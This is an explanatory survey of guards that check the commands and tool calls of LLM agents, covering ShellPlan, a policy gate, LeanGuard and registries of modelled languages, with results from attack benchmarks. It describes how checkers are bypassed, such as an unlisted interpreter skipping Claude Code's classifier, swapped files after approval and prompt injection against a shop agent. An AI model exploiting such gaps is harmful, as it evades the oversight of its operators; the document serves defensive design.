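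*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the technique to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill declares its capabilities, such as reading files or contacting the network. An analyser collects every effect that the instructions in each script could have, describing a file path by a pattern and a number by a range. At a loop, it repeats the analysis until the set of effects stops growing, making the descriptions coarser if necessary to ensure that it stops. If a script executes code that it builds while running, or starts a program that nobody has analysed, the analyser records "any effect". The script passes only if the declared capabilities cover every effect in the set.

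In symbols, let *E* be the set of outcomes an action can really have, *Ê* the set that the guard computes, and *P* the set that the policy permits. The guard makes sure that *E* ⊆ *Ê*, meaning that *Ê* contains everything in *E*. Its verdict then depends on how *Ê* compares with *P*:

- **Allow:** every outcome in *Ê* is permitted.
- **Deny:** no outcome in *Ê* is permitted.
- **Undecided:** *Ê* contains both permitted and forbidden outcomes.

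If the guard cannot parse a command, it cannot rule out any effect the command might have, so it answers "undecided" without needing a separate rule for such commands.

### A path known only by its beginning

Suppose the policy lets an agent write files anywhere inside `/project/build/` and nowhere else. The agent proposes a command that writes one file. The path begins with `/project/build/report-` and ends with a version number that another program will supply when the command runs.

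The guard can describe the path by its known beginning, or prefix, which stands for every string that starts with those characters. *Whole-value analysis by abstract interpretation* (2026) uses the same kind of description, the "prefix domain", as one of several ways to analyse text. Every string that starts with `/project/build/report-` also starts with `/project/build/`, so all the possible paths are permitted and the guard returns "allow" without having the file's full name.

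If the known prefix is only `/project/` and a variable supplies the next folder, the path could be `/project/build/log.txt`, which is permitted, or `/project/src/main.py`, which is not, so the verdict is "undecided". The variable may always contain "build", but the guard's description doesn't include that information. If the path began with `/home/` instead, no ending could make it permitted, so the verdict would be "deny".

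Whether a guard answers "undecided" also depends on the description it uses. Suppose the policy also permits `/project/backup/`, and a script writes to either `/project/build/log` or `/project/backup/log`, depending on some condition. Where the script's two branches meet, the prefix domain keeps only the longest common beginning of the two paths, `/project/b`. That prefix also covers `/project/bin/`, which is forbidden, so the guard answers "undecided" even though both paths are permitted. A guard that kept a short list of complete strings would allow the script. More precise descriptions usually take more computation, and because of Rice's theorem, none can eliminate false alarms for all programs.

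This example assumes that a path leads where its text suggests. A real guard cannot assume this, because a path can contain steps back to a parent folder or pass through a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points somewhere else. The gate in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) resolves symbolic links before judging a path. When part of a path is unknown, the guard must also show that the missing part cannot redirect the path. If it cannot show this, it must answer "undecided", even for the version-number command.

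### Verdicts for a sequence of actions

Agents often chain several commands in one request. The guard checks each command and returns the highest-ranked verdict, where deny outranks undecided and undecided outranks allow.

| | Allow | Undecided | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow** | Allow | Undecided | Deny |
| **Undecided** | Undecided | Undecided | Deny |
| **Deny** | Deny | Deny | Deny |

A sequence of ten allowed commands and one undecided command is therefore undecided. If a twelfth command is forbidden, the guard denies the whole sequence, and nobody needs to resolve the undecided command.

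The table is the rule for "and" in a three-valued logic devised by the mathematician Stephen Kleene, with "allow" as yes and "deny" as no. *ACaM* (2026), which models the capabilities of AI agents for security analysis, uses this logic for partly unsettled conditions. Settling an unknown part can turn an unknown result into a yes or a no, but it can never change a result that is already yes or no. A guard can therefore deny a sequence early, since later information can't contradict the denial.

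Access-control software used a similar ranking long before LLM agents existed. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms* describes a "deny overrides" rule in which a deny takes precedence over an "indeterminate", which in turn takes precedence over a permit.

*Combining algorithm combining orders*, a 2008 OASIS mailing-list message about the access-policy language XACML, argues against turning every undecided verdict into a deny at once, even though the action doesn't run in either case. A deny produced at a low level may carry through to the final decision, whereas a definite result at a higher level could have replaced an undecided one. For an agent, the higher level might be a person who can approve undecided actions but not forbidden ones, and who therefore needs to know which kind each action is.

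Ranking the answers doesn't by itself make a guard sound. *Jev-Guard* (2026) ranks "block" above "ask" and "ask" above "allow", and in automated runs both "block" and "ask" stop the action. But its "allow" is based on a trained model's score, and changes to "ask" if the score is below 0.55. The guard can therefore allow an action based on an estimate, without computing a set that contains all of the action's effects.

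Combining separate verdicts also assumes that the guard judged each command under the conditions in which it will run. An earlier command may change the working folder, so that a later one writes somewhere unexpected. According to Jing, the gate cannot carry such changes from one statement to the next. Some policies also restrict combinations of actions. An agent may be allowed to read customer records or contact a website, but not to do one after the other. The guard has to judge the whole sequence to apply such a policy.

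### What an "allow" guarantees

If the guard never turns "undecided" into "allow", every action it allows has only permitted effects. This follows from *E* ⊆ *Ê* ⊆ *P*. It holds even if the guard can analyse very few commands and nobody foresaw a particular attack. If a person approves an undecided action, the guarantee doesn't cover that action, but it still covers the ones the guard allowed.

The guarantee doesn't limit how often a guard answers "undecided", so a guard that gave that answer to everything would satisfy it. Amer and colleagues add that withholding something permitted can cause harm. For instance, a guard that holds up an urgent security update leaves the machine exposed.

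*LEANGUARD* proves a guarantee of this kind for a guard that can only allow or deny a call. The guard denies the call if the evaluation produces an error. Otherwise, it allows the call only if at least one permission applies, every requirement holds and no prohibition applies.

The guarantee is easy to lose without noticing. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, using two types of rule. A precondition lets a call proceed only if a stated condition holds, and a "forbidden" rule stops a call if a stated condition holds. When the fact needed to test the condition is missing, the precondition blocks the call, but the "forbidden" rule lets it pass. For example, one "forbidden" rule for an airline stops changes to the flights on a basic-economy ticket. If the system has no record of the cabin class, that rule doesn't stop the change, whereas a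 precondition requiring some other cabin class would. *NOMOS* prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation, but any remaining "forbidden" rules still don't block a call when the fact they test is missing.

The guarantee also depends on *E* ⊆ *Ê*, meaning the model of effects must leave nothing out. *LEANGUARD* explicitly assumes that the guard's observations match the real environment and that every consequential call passes through the guard. It also acknowledges that the result is only as good as the specification that people reviewed. Jing's gate models only file system effects, so its "allow" gives no assurance about the network. Metere notes that an agent can reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message without using any declared capability, and that files can change between the check and the action.

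Even a complete model has to be implemented in software. Metere proves that the method is sound if the analyser over-approximates each script's effects. The released implementation searches Python, shell and JavaScript code for known patterns, and treats known ways of executing generated code as "any effect". It passes all 53 of its tests, but the proof applies only if the patterns catch every construct that can have an effect. Most of the blocklist writers in Chen and Lin's study didn't achieve the same kind of completeness, which they also needed.

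## How does a guard that admits only what it models work?

After finding gaps in the command checkers of eight coding agents, Li built a replacement called ShellPlan. ShellPlan admits a command only if it has an explicit description of every part: the syntax, the programs, their arguments and the files the command opens. It then carries out that description itself and never gives the original text to a shell.

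The eight checkers pass the text to a shell, which processes it before any program runs. According to *3.1.1 Shell Operation* in GNU's Bash manual, Bash breaks its input into words and operators, groups them into commands and performs expansions, such as replacing a file pattern with the names that match it. It then sets up any redirections and runs the result. A checker that passes on the text has to predict all of this correctly. ShellPlan performs these steps itself for a small part of Bash, so no shell can interpret the text differently after ShellPlan approves it.

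### Compiling a command into a plan

ShellPlan turns the text into a plan, a tree whose leaves are single commands of the form ⟨*A*, *w*₀ *w*₁ … *w*ₙ, *R*⟩. *A* holds any variable assignments before the program's name, *w*₀ is the name, and the remaining words are its arguments. *R* is an ordered list of redirections, which connect the program's input or output to a file. Commands can run one after another, depend on whether the previous one succeeded, or form a pipeline, in which each program reads the previous one's output.

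The program's name must be plain text, because if a variable supplied it, ShellPlan couldn't determine in advance which program's description to use. Arguments can contain variables, file patterns and nested commands whose output becomes part of the argument. Each nested command must compile to a smaller plan and pass the same checks.

Much of Bash lies outside this subset. For example, ShellPlan does not model changing the working folder or the tilde that stands for a user's home folder. When a command uses such a feature, ShellPlan escalates the command with a code that gives the reason.

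### Describing what a program may do

ShellPlan has positive specifications for 20 utilities, including `cat`, `grep`, `sort`, `find` and the read-only functions of git. Each specification lists the options a program may take, which of them need a value, and how many operands (arguments that aren't options, usually file names) may follow. For instance, `uniq`, which merges repeated lines, may have at most one operand, because it treats a second one as its output file. `sort` may not use the options that name an output file or a helper program.

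ShellPlan escalates any option that nobody has described, because it checks for arguments it can accept. Mistral Vibe's hand-written checks instead test for arguments to refuse, so they can miss such an option.

The text editor `sed` is harder to describe because its arguments contain small scripts that can write files or start programs. ShellPlan first runs the script on empty input in `sed`'s sandbox mode, which rejects instructions that do either, and then uses the same mode for the real run.

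This kind of description doesn't work for a shell or a Python interpreter, whose arguments can contain any program. ShellPlan escalates all interpreters, along with programs such as `xargs` whose purpose is to start other programs. It also refuses to start any program whose file is inside the project, because an attacker could have planted it there under a trusted name.

### Checking files and repository settings

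A read-only policy lets a command send output only to `/dev/null`, a special file that discards everything. When a policy permits writing inside the project, the file system can change between the check and the write, so ShellPlan checks the target's path in advance and again when it opens the file. During the second check, it walks down from the project's top folder one level at a time and refuses to follow symbolic links. Before emptying an existing file, it confirms that the file has no second name elsewhere, since writing to it could otherwise change something outside the project.

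Git needs its own check because a repository's settings can make it start other programs. Those settings are stored in the project's files, so whoever supplied the project may also have chosen them. ShellPlan reads the settings of the project's repository and every repository nested inside it, and runs git only if every setting is on a list of permitted settings. It also escalates a pipeline in which another command could write a file while git is running, because that command might change the settings after the check.

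### One pipeline from text to admission

Suppose an agent wants to count how often each line containing "import" occurs in a Python file. It proposes `grep import src/app.py | sort | uniq -c`, and the guard applies the read-only policy from Li's tests. Li's paper doesn't trace this command, but its rules imply the following steps.

1. ShellPlan compiles the text into a pipeline of three commands. None has an assignment, a variable or a redirection.
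2. It looks up `grep`, `sort` and `uniq`. The policy permits all three, and each has a specification.
3. It checks the arguments. `grep` has a search pattern and one file to read. `sort` has no arguments, so it can only read from the pipeline and write back to it. `uniq` has an option that counts repeats and no operands, which is within its limit of one.
4. It finds no redirections to check and no use of git, so it admits the plan.
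5. It locates each program, confirms that the file is outside the project, and checks the final arguments once more. It then starts the three programs directly through `execve`, the operating-system call that runs a program with a ready-made list of arguments.

The repeated check in the last step would matter if a variable had supplied the file's name, because the actual argument would then be available to ShellPlan only after expansion. If the variable's value contained an unquoted wildcard, ShellPlan would stop.

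A small change can also put a harmless command outside the model. If the agent replaced `uniq -c` with `nl`, which numbers lines, ShellPlan would escalate the whole pipeline because `nl` isn't among the 18 permitted programs. It would also escalate the pipeline if the agent first changed into the `src` folder.

### What the theorems guarantee

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. One, called single interpretation, limits what ShellPlan starts. If ShellPlan escalates a command, it starts none of the command's programs and opens none of the files in its redirections, though it may run a few fixed read-only probes, such as the one that reads git's settings. If it admits a command, every process it starts directly is either a probe or a program in the plan that passed all the checks, and no part of the command's text reaches a shell.

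The other theorem, effect containment, covers what those programs do when they run. It applies only if every program in the plan has a specification. In that case, the only processes that run are the programs in the plan, the probes, and any helpers that trusted settings call for. Apart from what those helpers write, the only files that change are permitted redirection targets, temporary files that `sort` creates, and an index that git refreshes when it reports a project's status or differences.

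Effect containment rests on two assumptions:

- The programs, settings and environment variables that come from outside the project are trustworthy. The attacker controls only the files inside it and the text the agent reads.
- Each specified program interprets its options as the specification describes, and has no effects beyond those listed above.

The guard depends most on the assumption about program behaviour, which requires its model to leave nothing out for 20 programs that other people wrote. Li tested this assumption by checking whether each of 1,213 options takes the next word as its value. If the guard and the program handled an option differently, the guard could treat a file name as a harmless setting. An early version of ShellPlan had nine such mismatches and the final version had none. Li also tried the 85 permitted git settings with nine git functions, and none of the 765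 runs started an unexpected program.

These tests make the assumption credible for the versions that Li installed, but a later release could give a familiar option a new effect. Developers can also permit a program without a specification, such as a test runner, but effect containment then no longer applies to the plan.

### How ShellPlan did against attacks

Under read-only policies, ShellPlan admitted none of the 4,174 attack commands that Li had used to test the eight agents' checkers. A guard that refused everything would score equally well, so a test that also gives agents legitimate work is more useful. Li gave ten language models ordinary tasks and nine tasks containing attacks, and compared ShellPlan with other defences. The three guards had matching permissions, and nobody was present to approve escalated commands, so those commands did not run.

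| Guard | Successful attack runs (of 90) | 95% interval for the success rate | Median gate time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 58.7–77.5% | 0 ms |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 51.9–71.5% | 2.11 ms |
| Language model as judge | 6 | 3.1–13.8% | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 0–4.1% | 1.28 ms |

ShellPlan blocked commands in 71 of its 90 attack runs, so the result doesn't just reflect models declining to try. The six strongest models still completed all 36 of their standard development tasks, although smaller models lost more work to escalations.

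ShellPlan's advantage over the judge is less certain than its advantage over Roo Code's checker. The intervals for ShellPlan and the judge overlap slightly, and the 90 runs repeat the same nine tasks with different models, so they provide less evidence than 90 unrelated attacks would. ShellPlan is clearly faster, because it only compares a command with local descriptions, while the judge was a remote model.

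In a further 250 runs designed to evade detection, no attack succeeded against ShellPlan, although the models made active attempts in 208 of them. Attacks succeeded 146 times without a guard, 138 times with Roo Code's checker, 129 times with Cline's and 39 times with OpenCode's. Li ran ShellPlan separately in this test, on a second machine with the same settings.

Li both designed ShellPlan and assembled the attacks. Of the 4,174 commands, 2,685 came from automatic mutation, 968 from templates and 405 from combinations of shell syntax. Another 55 misused documented features of permitted programs, and 28 targeted files in the project. Only 33 reproduced attacks from published security advisories. Li added the specifications because of the early prototype's failures on the 55 commands that misuse permitted programs. The final score of zero on those 55 shows that the repair worked, but is weaker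 evidence of how ShellPlan would handle attacks that nobody had thought of.

Li looked for such attacks. Reviews of two earlier versions found 14 security flaws, including ways to write outside the project. The final version withstood 21 new active probes and 207 further attacks from red-teaming with several models, but its review found one gap in the mode that permits writing.

Li tested ShellPlan on commands from 48 recordings of other developers' agents fixing real software, and set the test plan before running any of them. ShellPlan admitted 348 commands under the read-only policy. Only five changed a file, in each case because git refreshed its index, which the theorem allows. The recordings contained ordinary work, so they test whether the model of effects is accurate but not how well it withstands a determined attacker.

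### Judging the action instead of the text

Jing's policy gate, from October 2026, receives a record called a *realised action* instead of the text of a command. A separate component, the realiser, produces this record from the text. The record contains the verb (the operation), its operands, the number of targets that expansion added, and the location of each path. If the command gives the program's path, the record also contains a fingerprint of the program file's contents.

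The realiser models less shell syntax than ShellPlan does. It marks pipelines, subshells, nested commands and grouped commands as undecidable. The gate therefore wouldn't automatically allow the `grep` pipeline above, even though it only reads a file. When commands are separated by a semicolon or a new line, the gate checks each one. It denies the whole sequence if it denies any command, and sends the sequence for review if the commands act on more than one object.

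The gate applies seven rules to each realised action:

1. It withholds permission if the realiser could not describe the action or if the gate itself has an internal error.
2. It treats certain verbs as sensitive, but can relax this according to the effect of the action, whatever the verb's name.
3. It identifies the program by its name, its position in the command, and the contents and attributes of its file.
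4. It judges each target by the zone in which it really lies, after following symbolic links.
5. It protects the top folder of the workspace itself.
6. It considers how many objects the action affects and whether expansion added any.
7. It compares the objects the action affects with those the agent declared, and requires the declaration to cover them all.

The gate uses zones instead of a list of forbidden paths. Jing's test machine had five zones: the working area, a protected area that the agent's account could technically write to, an area reserved for the administrator, a writable area outside the workspace, and everything else.

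A gate that identifies programs by a fingerprint of their contents can recognise a renamed copy, because the fingerprint stays the same. To refuse the copy, though, the gate needs a register of known programs, which somebody has to maintain.

Jing stresses that the gate never parses shell syntax, but the realiser still has to interpret the text, and its mistakes reach the gate. In an earlier version, a command that failed to parse produced an empty list of arguments, so the gate had no target to check and therefore nothing to deny. Jing changed the realiser so that commands that fail to parse are refused.

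An agent can avoid this step by submitting a structured intent, which specifies an operation, absolute paths and typed arguments. The guard then doesn't have to interpret text, but the agent has to produce intents in this format. ShellPlan instead works with the commands that coding agents already write.

The gate gave the expected verdict on all 61 cases in Jing's main test, whether or not the agent had declared its targets. Jing wrote the cases, the rules and the deliberately damaged versions used to test them, and acknowledges that he or she may have overlooked the same problem in all three. In an experiment on a real machine, consulting the gate reduced harmful effects from 25 to zero.

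The gate did less well on 216 commands adapted from Jing's earlier Windows benchmark. It allowed 30 that it should not have allowed under the original expectations. Jing attributes 20 of these to faults in adapting the cases and says that only the other 10 could be blind spots of the gate. Those 10 arise because the Windows policy protects certain folders by name, while the Linux gate checks only zones.

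The Windows study, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), places the gate in a larger system. A planner drafts actions, the gate checks them, an executor runs the ones it approves, and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval works once and only for the exact contents that the gate checked. Jing added this restriction after a test showed that someone could get a file approved, replace it, and run the replacement.

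On 117 attacks that Jing wrote for the Windows benchmark, the success rate was 98.3% without a guard, 43.6% with a gate that matched strings, and 30.8% with the full system. An operating-system sandbox lowered it further, to 7.7%. These figures treat every request for approval as if the agent had approved it, so they overstate the success rate for a system with an attentive person. The 7.7% figure came from a model of the sandbox. Rerunning 66 relevant attacks with the real sandbox gave a similar rate of 7.6%, though the results for individual attacks often differed.

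In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) question whether anyone should try to predict what a shell command will do, arguing that its effects depend too much on the circumstances in which it runs. Their system instead runs the command in a monitored sandbox and checks its effects before applying any file changes.

### Tool calls without a shell

Most other tools are easier to model. A shop's refund function has a fixed name and typed arguments, so a guard doesn't need to work out where one command ends and another begins. But the same call can be right or wrong depending on who owns the order, what the agent has already done and what the customer has agreed to. *LEANGUARD* (November 2026) describes a guard that checks these circumstances against policies written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker.

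When the model proposes a tool call, LeanGuard takes a snapshot of the application's data, checks the arguments, and derives the facts the policy needs. It doesn't count the model's assertions or text in a tool's output as evidence. In the paper's main example, an injected instruction leads a shop's agent to try to charge the price difference on an exchange to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms on a trusted screen, and LeanGuard admits a corrected call.

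The policies can also refer to past events. A rule can require that a condition held at the previous relevant event, that something happened at some earlier time, or that a condition has held continuously since some event. For example, a policy can require the agent to read an order before changing that same order. LeanGuard records each admitted call before the tool runs, so if a payment times out and nobody knows whether it went through, the agent can't simply send it again.

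LeanGuard treats a missing fact as an error instead of as "false", and an error always leads to a refusal. Otherwise, a missing record of a cancellation could satisfy a rule that requires an order not to be cancelled. When somebody builds the policy, Lean verifies the proof that the guard applies its policies correctly, so no call has to wait for a new proof.

For the customer-service tests, a language model drafted rules from each company's written policy, and the researchers corrected them by hand, producing 45 rules for 43 tools. *NOMOS* shows how easily automatic drafting goes wrong. A language model was given the instruction to authenticate a customer before any action, and it wrote a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, so no conversation could begin properly. The *NOMOS* compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and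 13% of those for a shop because of structural faults like this one.

With the surviving rules in force, the share of data-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent also made far fewer data-changing calls, 116 instead of 353.

### What LeanGuard stopped

The LeanGuard researchers took their tasks from two existing benchmarks, but they wrote the policies themselves and selected the cases they could run. They tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Without a guard, the models carried out at least 33 data-changing calls that the policies forbid, compared with none with LeanGuard.

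That zero holds by construction, because the same policies define a violation and block it. The researchers also had a language model check the conversations for breaches of the companies' original written policies. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without a guard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and its feedback. This measure is more independent but rough, because the judge was one of the models under test and sometimes ignored facts that LeanGuard had checked. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

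The other benchmark, DTap, contains prompt-injection attacks, which use hostile instructions to try to take over the agent. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect ones (hidden in material the agent reads) from 22.3% to 3.8%. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because many of them required changing data and the researchers had given the agents permission only to read it.

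The telecom tasks are a fairer test of the guard because few of the legitimate ones required the agent to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%. Of the 5,792 calls across DTap that LeanGuard stopped because it couldn't model their effects, almost half were general shell commands. In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, it had admitted no call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false statement about a bill, and a guard on tool calls does not examine replies.

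### Correcting a refused call

LeanGuard can tell the agent which rule a call failed and add a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm. In τ²-bench, replacing a bare refusal with this feedback reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. The number of refused actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 34 to 48. That is only 9.1% of the refused actions, partly because the policy would never allow many of them.

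The researchers also built a search that corrects a call without asking the model. It tries up to 32 small changes to the arguments and returns one only if Lean can prove that the policy admits it. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. The search can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller sum. That condition matters because a corrected call may satisfy the policy but no longer do what the user wanted.

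Of 1,613 refusals, 252 were due to argument values, and the search found a provable correction for 88 of those, in a median time of two milliseconds. Most corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran the search on recorded conversations, so no agent has yet received one of these corrections while working. In 22 cases, the agent later made the same correction itself, and it completed the task in 16 of them.

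## How does a registry of modelled languages keep allowlists consistent?

A guard needs an analyser to work out what a script may do before letting an agent run it. The software that runs the agent also needs a runtime allowlist of the interpreters, programs and tools that may start. (An interpreter is a program, such as `python3`, that runs code in a particular language.) People often maintain both by hand, with the analyser in the guard's source code and the allowlist in a settings file. If somebody changes one and forgets the other, the agent may start an interpreter for a language the guard can't analyse, or wait for permission to run code that the guard could have approved.

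A modelled-language registry is a single table of the languages the guard can analyse. The software either derives its runtime allowlists from this table or checks them against it. "Language" here means a programming or query language such as Bash, Python or SQL, although a text classifier needs a similar list of the human languages it supports. The term isn't established, and ShellPlan, Jing's gate and Claude Code each document only some of the parts. The registry described here combines those parts into a design that hasn't been tested as a whole.

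### An interpreter missing from a list

Claude Code's auto mode shows why the lists need to agree. In this mode, now the default for new terminal sessions, a second model, the classifier, takes over reviewing actions from the user. The user's allow rules take effect before the classifier, so a rule that allows every Python command would let any Python script run without review. Claude Code therefore suspends such rules when a session enters auto mode and restores them when it leaves. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, it suspends rules that allow all shell commands, any use of an interpreter, or a package manager's commands for running scripts.

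To do this, Claude Code needs a list of programs that can run code. Chen and Lin found by experiment that the list includes ten interpreters, six package-manager commands, and three programs that open local or remote shells. They also found that it omitted at least one program that can run arbitrary code and comes with every common Linux distribution. People mainly use that program for something else, which may be why nobody listed it. The omission matters only if a user has an allow rule for the program, because the rule then stays in force in auto mode and the program's commands skip the classifier.

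Many users write broad rules that permit a whole language at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It puts rules that allow any shell command at 5% and rules that allow an interpreter at another 43%. The interpreters it names as examples, Python and Node, are both on the suspension list.

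It is unclear whether Anthropic has closed the gap. Chen and Lin reported it to the company but mention no fix in their paper. Anthropic's documentation names only some of the programs on the list, and its release notes for October 30 to November 10, 2026 mention no change to the list. Since release *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.193*, operators can avoid depending on the list by turning on a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier.

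Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the list "best-effort" and warns that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

Anthropic has closed several similar gaps one at a time, each time adding a name or route that an existing rule should already have covered. Claude Code's Monitor tool also runs commands through the shell. Before version 2.1.236, auto mode left allow rules for Monitor in force, so a rule that covered the whole tool let its commands run without review. In November 2026, Claude Code began applying its path checks for `cp` and `mv` even when a command gives the program's full path. According to Anthropic's release notes, an earlier release extended deny rules to commands inside certain wrapper programs, which start another program under changed conditions.

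Drift can also occur inside a guard. Jing's gate accepts either a shell command or a structured request, and a different component prepares each for judgement. The two components assigned different roles to one field, so the gate gave opposite verdicts on the same request depending on how it arrived. A set of 313 test cases from the earlier Windows study hadn't revealed this. Jing found the fault only after writing tests that sent the same request through both routes.

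### What a registry entry contains

An entry has to connect a language with the programs that run it and with the evidence that the guard can analyse it. At a minimum, it would record:

- the language and the interpreter versions that the model covers
- every name that starts the interpreter, with a fingerprint of each program file
- the modelled subset, meaning the parts of the language that the guard can analyse
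- the ways code can reach the interpreter, such as a file, an argument or input from another program
- the analyser's version
- the tests that the analyser passed, and the interpreter version used for them

Each name needs a fingerprint that identifies the program it will run, because the same name can start different programs. On Debian, `sh` normally starts a shell called Dash, while on some other systems it starts Bash. A model of Bash doesn't necessarily describe Dash, even though many scripts run in both.

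The modelled subset is usually the hardest part to write. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working example in an agent that answers questions about medicines. The agent writes short Python programs to query databases. Before running a program, the system parses it and rejects loops that may never end and any construct that executes newly built code. It also allows only listed modules and built-in functions. A program that passes runs in a sandbox with a time limit. If a program fails the check, the system uses a fixed retrieval function instead, so the user can still get an answer. Such a fallback is easy to provide for a database query, but a coding agent often has no ready-made substitute for a rejected script.

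*Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) describes a registry that comes close to the whole pattern, although its software, hurdy-gurdy, answers questions about programs and doesn't guard an agent. The registry covers 13 languages, including machine code for several processors and a notation for chemical reactions. Each language has a "covered fragment", and a program outside it produces an "unsupported" verdict that names the construct responsible. Language models wrote the translators between the languages, but only a person can register a translator, and the part of the system that answers questions never changes the registry. An agent's guard needs the same separation, because an agent that could edit the registry could add any language and then use it.

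*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a system for checking database changes that agents request. Its registry identifies each rule or piece of checking code by its type, name, version and hash, or fingerprint. Entries can be content-addressed, meaning that the system stores each one under the hash of its contents. Altering an entry changes its address, so existing references can't silently start pointing to the altered version.

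The supply of analysers limits how many languages a registry can cover. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers for program code, counted 99 for C and C++ and 86 for Java, but only six for Python and one for Go. Even these counts overstate how many analysers a guard could use, because a tool that searches for common security flaws doesn't necessarily work out everything a program could do.

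### The invariant

An invariant is a condition that must hold at all times. For the registry, it is that the runtime may start only code in a language that the guard models. Let *A* be the set of programs on the runtime allowlist, *L*(*p*) the set of languages that program *p* can execute, and *G* the set of languages in the registry. Then the lists agree on safety if

*L*(*p*) ⊆ *G* for every program *p* in *A*.

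The code must also use only the modelled subset of its language. A Python script that uses an unmodelled feature is still undecided, even though Python is in *G*.

The formula is only useful if *L*(*p*) is correct. For a file-copying program, *L*(*p*) is the empty set, because the program executes no code from the agent. But if a guard assumes the empty set whenever no language is recorded, an overlooked interpreter will satisfy the invariant, as Chen and Lin's missing program would. A safer registry requires an entry for every permitted program, even if the entry only states that the program runs no code from the agent. This takes more work than listing just the interpreters, but an omission then causes a false denial instead of letting an unreviewed script run.

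Li's ShellPlan follows this approach in its read-only policies, which allow a program to run only if ShellPlan's specification tables include it. ShellPlan also escalates all interpreters, so it satisfies the invariant without modelling what any of them runs.

Developers can write broader policies that permit programs without specifications, but somebody then has to keep a complete list of interpreters. ShellPlan labels such programs `outside_spec` to show that its guarantee about effects doesn't apply to them. Li tested one of these policies on commands from recorded software tasks. Of the 398 commands that ShellPlan admitted, 44 had effects that the read-only policy didn't permit. All 44 were runs of pytest, a program that executes a project's Python tests, and all had the label. These runs were ordinary development work, but the guard couldn't have determined their effects in advance.

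### Three ways to enforce it

One way is to generate the allowlist from the registry. When developers build a new version of the guard, a program reads the registry and lists the interpreters with current entries. If developers want to leave out a modelled language, they record that choice in the registry. The list matches the registry when it is generated, but the two can differ later if somebody edits the list or changes the registry without regenerating it. This method suits components that can't query the guard, such as a program that installs software on a new machine.

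Developers can also keep the registry and the allowlist as separate lists and compare them when the guard is built or started. The agent should not start if the allowlist includes a program that can execute an unmodelled language, but a warning is enough if the allowlist omits a modelled language. The comparison works even if different teams maintain the lists or users write their own rules.

Claude Code has a small check of this kind. Anthropic explains that it warns at start-up if a deny or ask rule names an unknown tool, unless the name contains an underscore or an asterisk. Anthropic also explains that users can change rules while Claude is working, and that the changes apply from its next tool call. A start-up check therefore isn't enough, because it would miss an interpreter that the user permitted later.

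The remaining method is to consult the registry at each decision. The guard identifies the program about to start, finds its entry, checks its fingerprint, and analyses the code. There is no second list to update, and a withdrawn entry stops applying immediately. If the guard cannot read the registry, it must return "undecided".

A table lookup can be fast. ShellPlan compiles a typical command and checks it against its policy in about 0.04 milliseconds, excluding the checks it makes during execution. Checking fingerprints can take longer. Jing's gate stores up to 4,096 fingerprints for files in protected areas and clears them all when the store is full. After a clear, checking a fixed set of files took 3.0 times as long for files under 16 kilobytes and 44.2 times as long for files over one megabyte. Interpreters are often larger than a megabyte, so a guard that clears its store this way would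 sometimes pause noticeably before starting one.

Lookup at each decision is the best default for a coding agent, since its code doesn't exist until shortly before it runs. Even code written in advance can be a poor guide to what an agent will run. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compares 40 skills with the commands Claude Sonnet 5 issued while following them. For 34.7% of the commands that ran, no code block in the skill had the same class of consequence. A team can compare allowlists in advance, but its guard still has to analyse each command the agent issues.

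### A registry with three languages

Suppose a company runs an agent that prepares sales reports. Its guard has models of parts of Bash, SQL and Python:

| Language | Interpreter names | Modelled subset | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | `bash` | Pipelines of programs with specifications | 5.2 |
| SQL | `sqlite3` | Single queries that read named tables | 3.45 |
| Python | `python3`, `python` | Arithmetic, text handling and printing | 3.13 |

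The company also keeps a runtime allowlist by hand. It contains `bash`, `python3` and `node`. Somebody added Node, which runs JavaScript, to try out a charting tool. The guard's developers later added the SQL model without telling the person who maintains the allowlist.

Node is the unsafe gap, because the allowlist permits it and the guard can't analyse JavaScript. If the software requires both the allowlist and the analyser to approve, the agent's JavaScript is undecided and the gap does no harm. If a match on the allowlist is enough, the script runs without any analysis. A match is generally enough for Claude Code's allow rules, which is why auto mode has to suspend the broad ones.

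The reverse gap affects SQL. The agent proposes `sqlite3 sales.db "SELECT total FROM orders"`, which reads one column from a table. The analyser could show that this is permitted, but the runtime blocks `sqlite3` because nobody added it to the allowlist. The same happens if the agent types `python` instead of `python3`. These false denials are more likely to attract attention than the Node entry, since somebody eventually notices the missing reports.

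Comparing the allowlist with the registry at start-up would keep the agent from running until somebody removed `node` from the allowlist or added a JavaScript model to the registry. It would also warn that the allowlist omits `sqlite3` and `python`. If the company generated the allowlist from the registry, the list would contain `bash`, `sqlite3`, `python3` and `python`.

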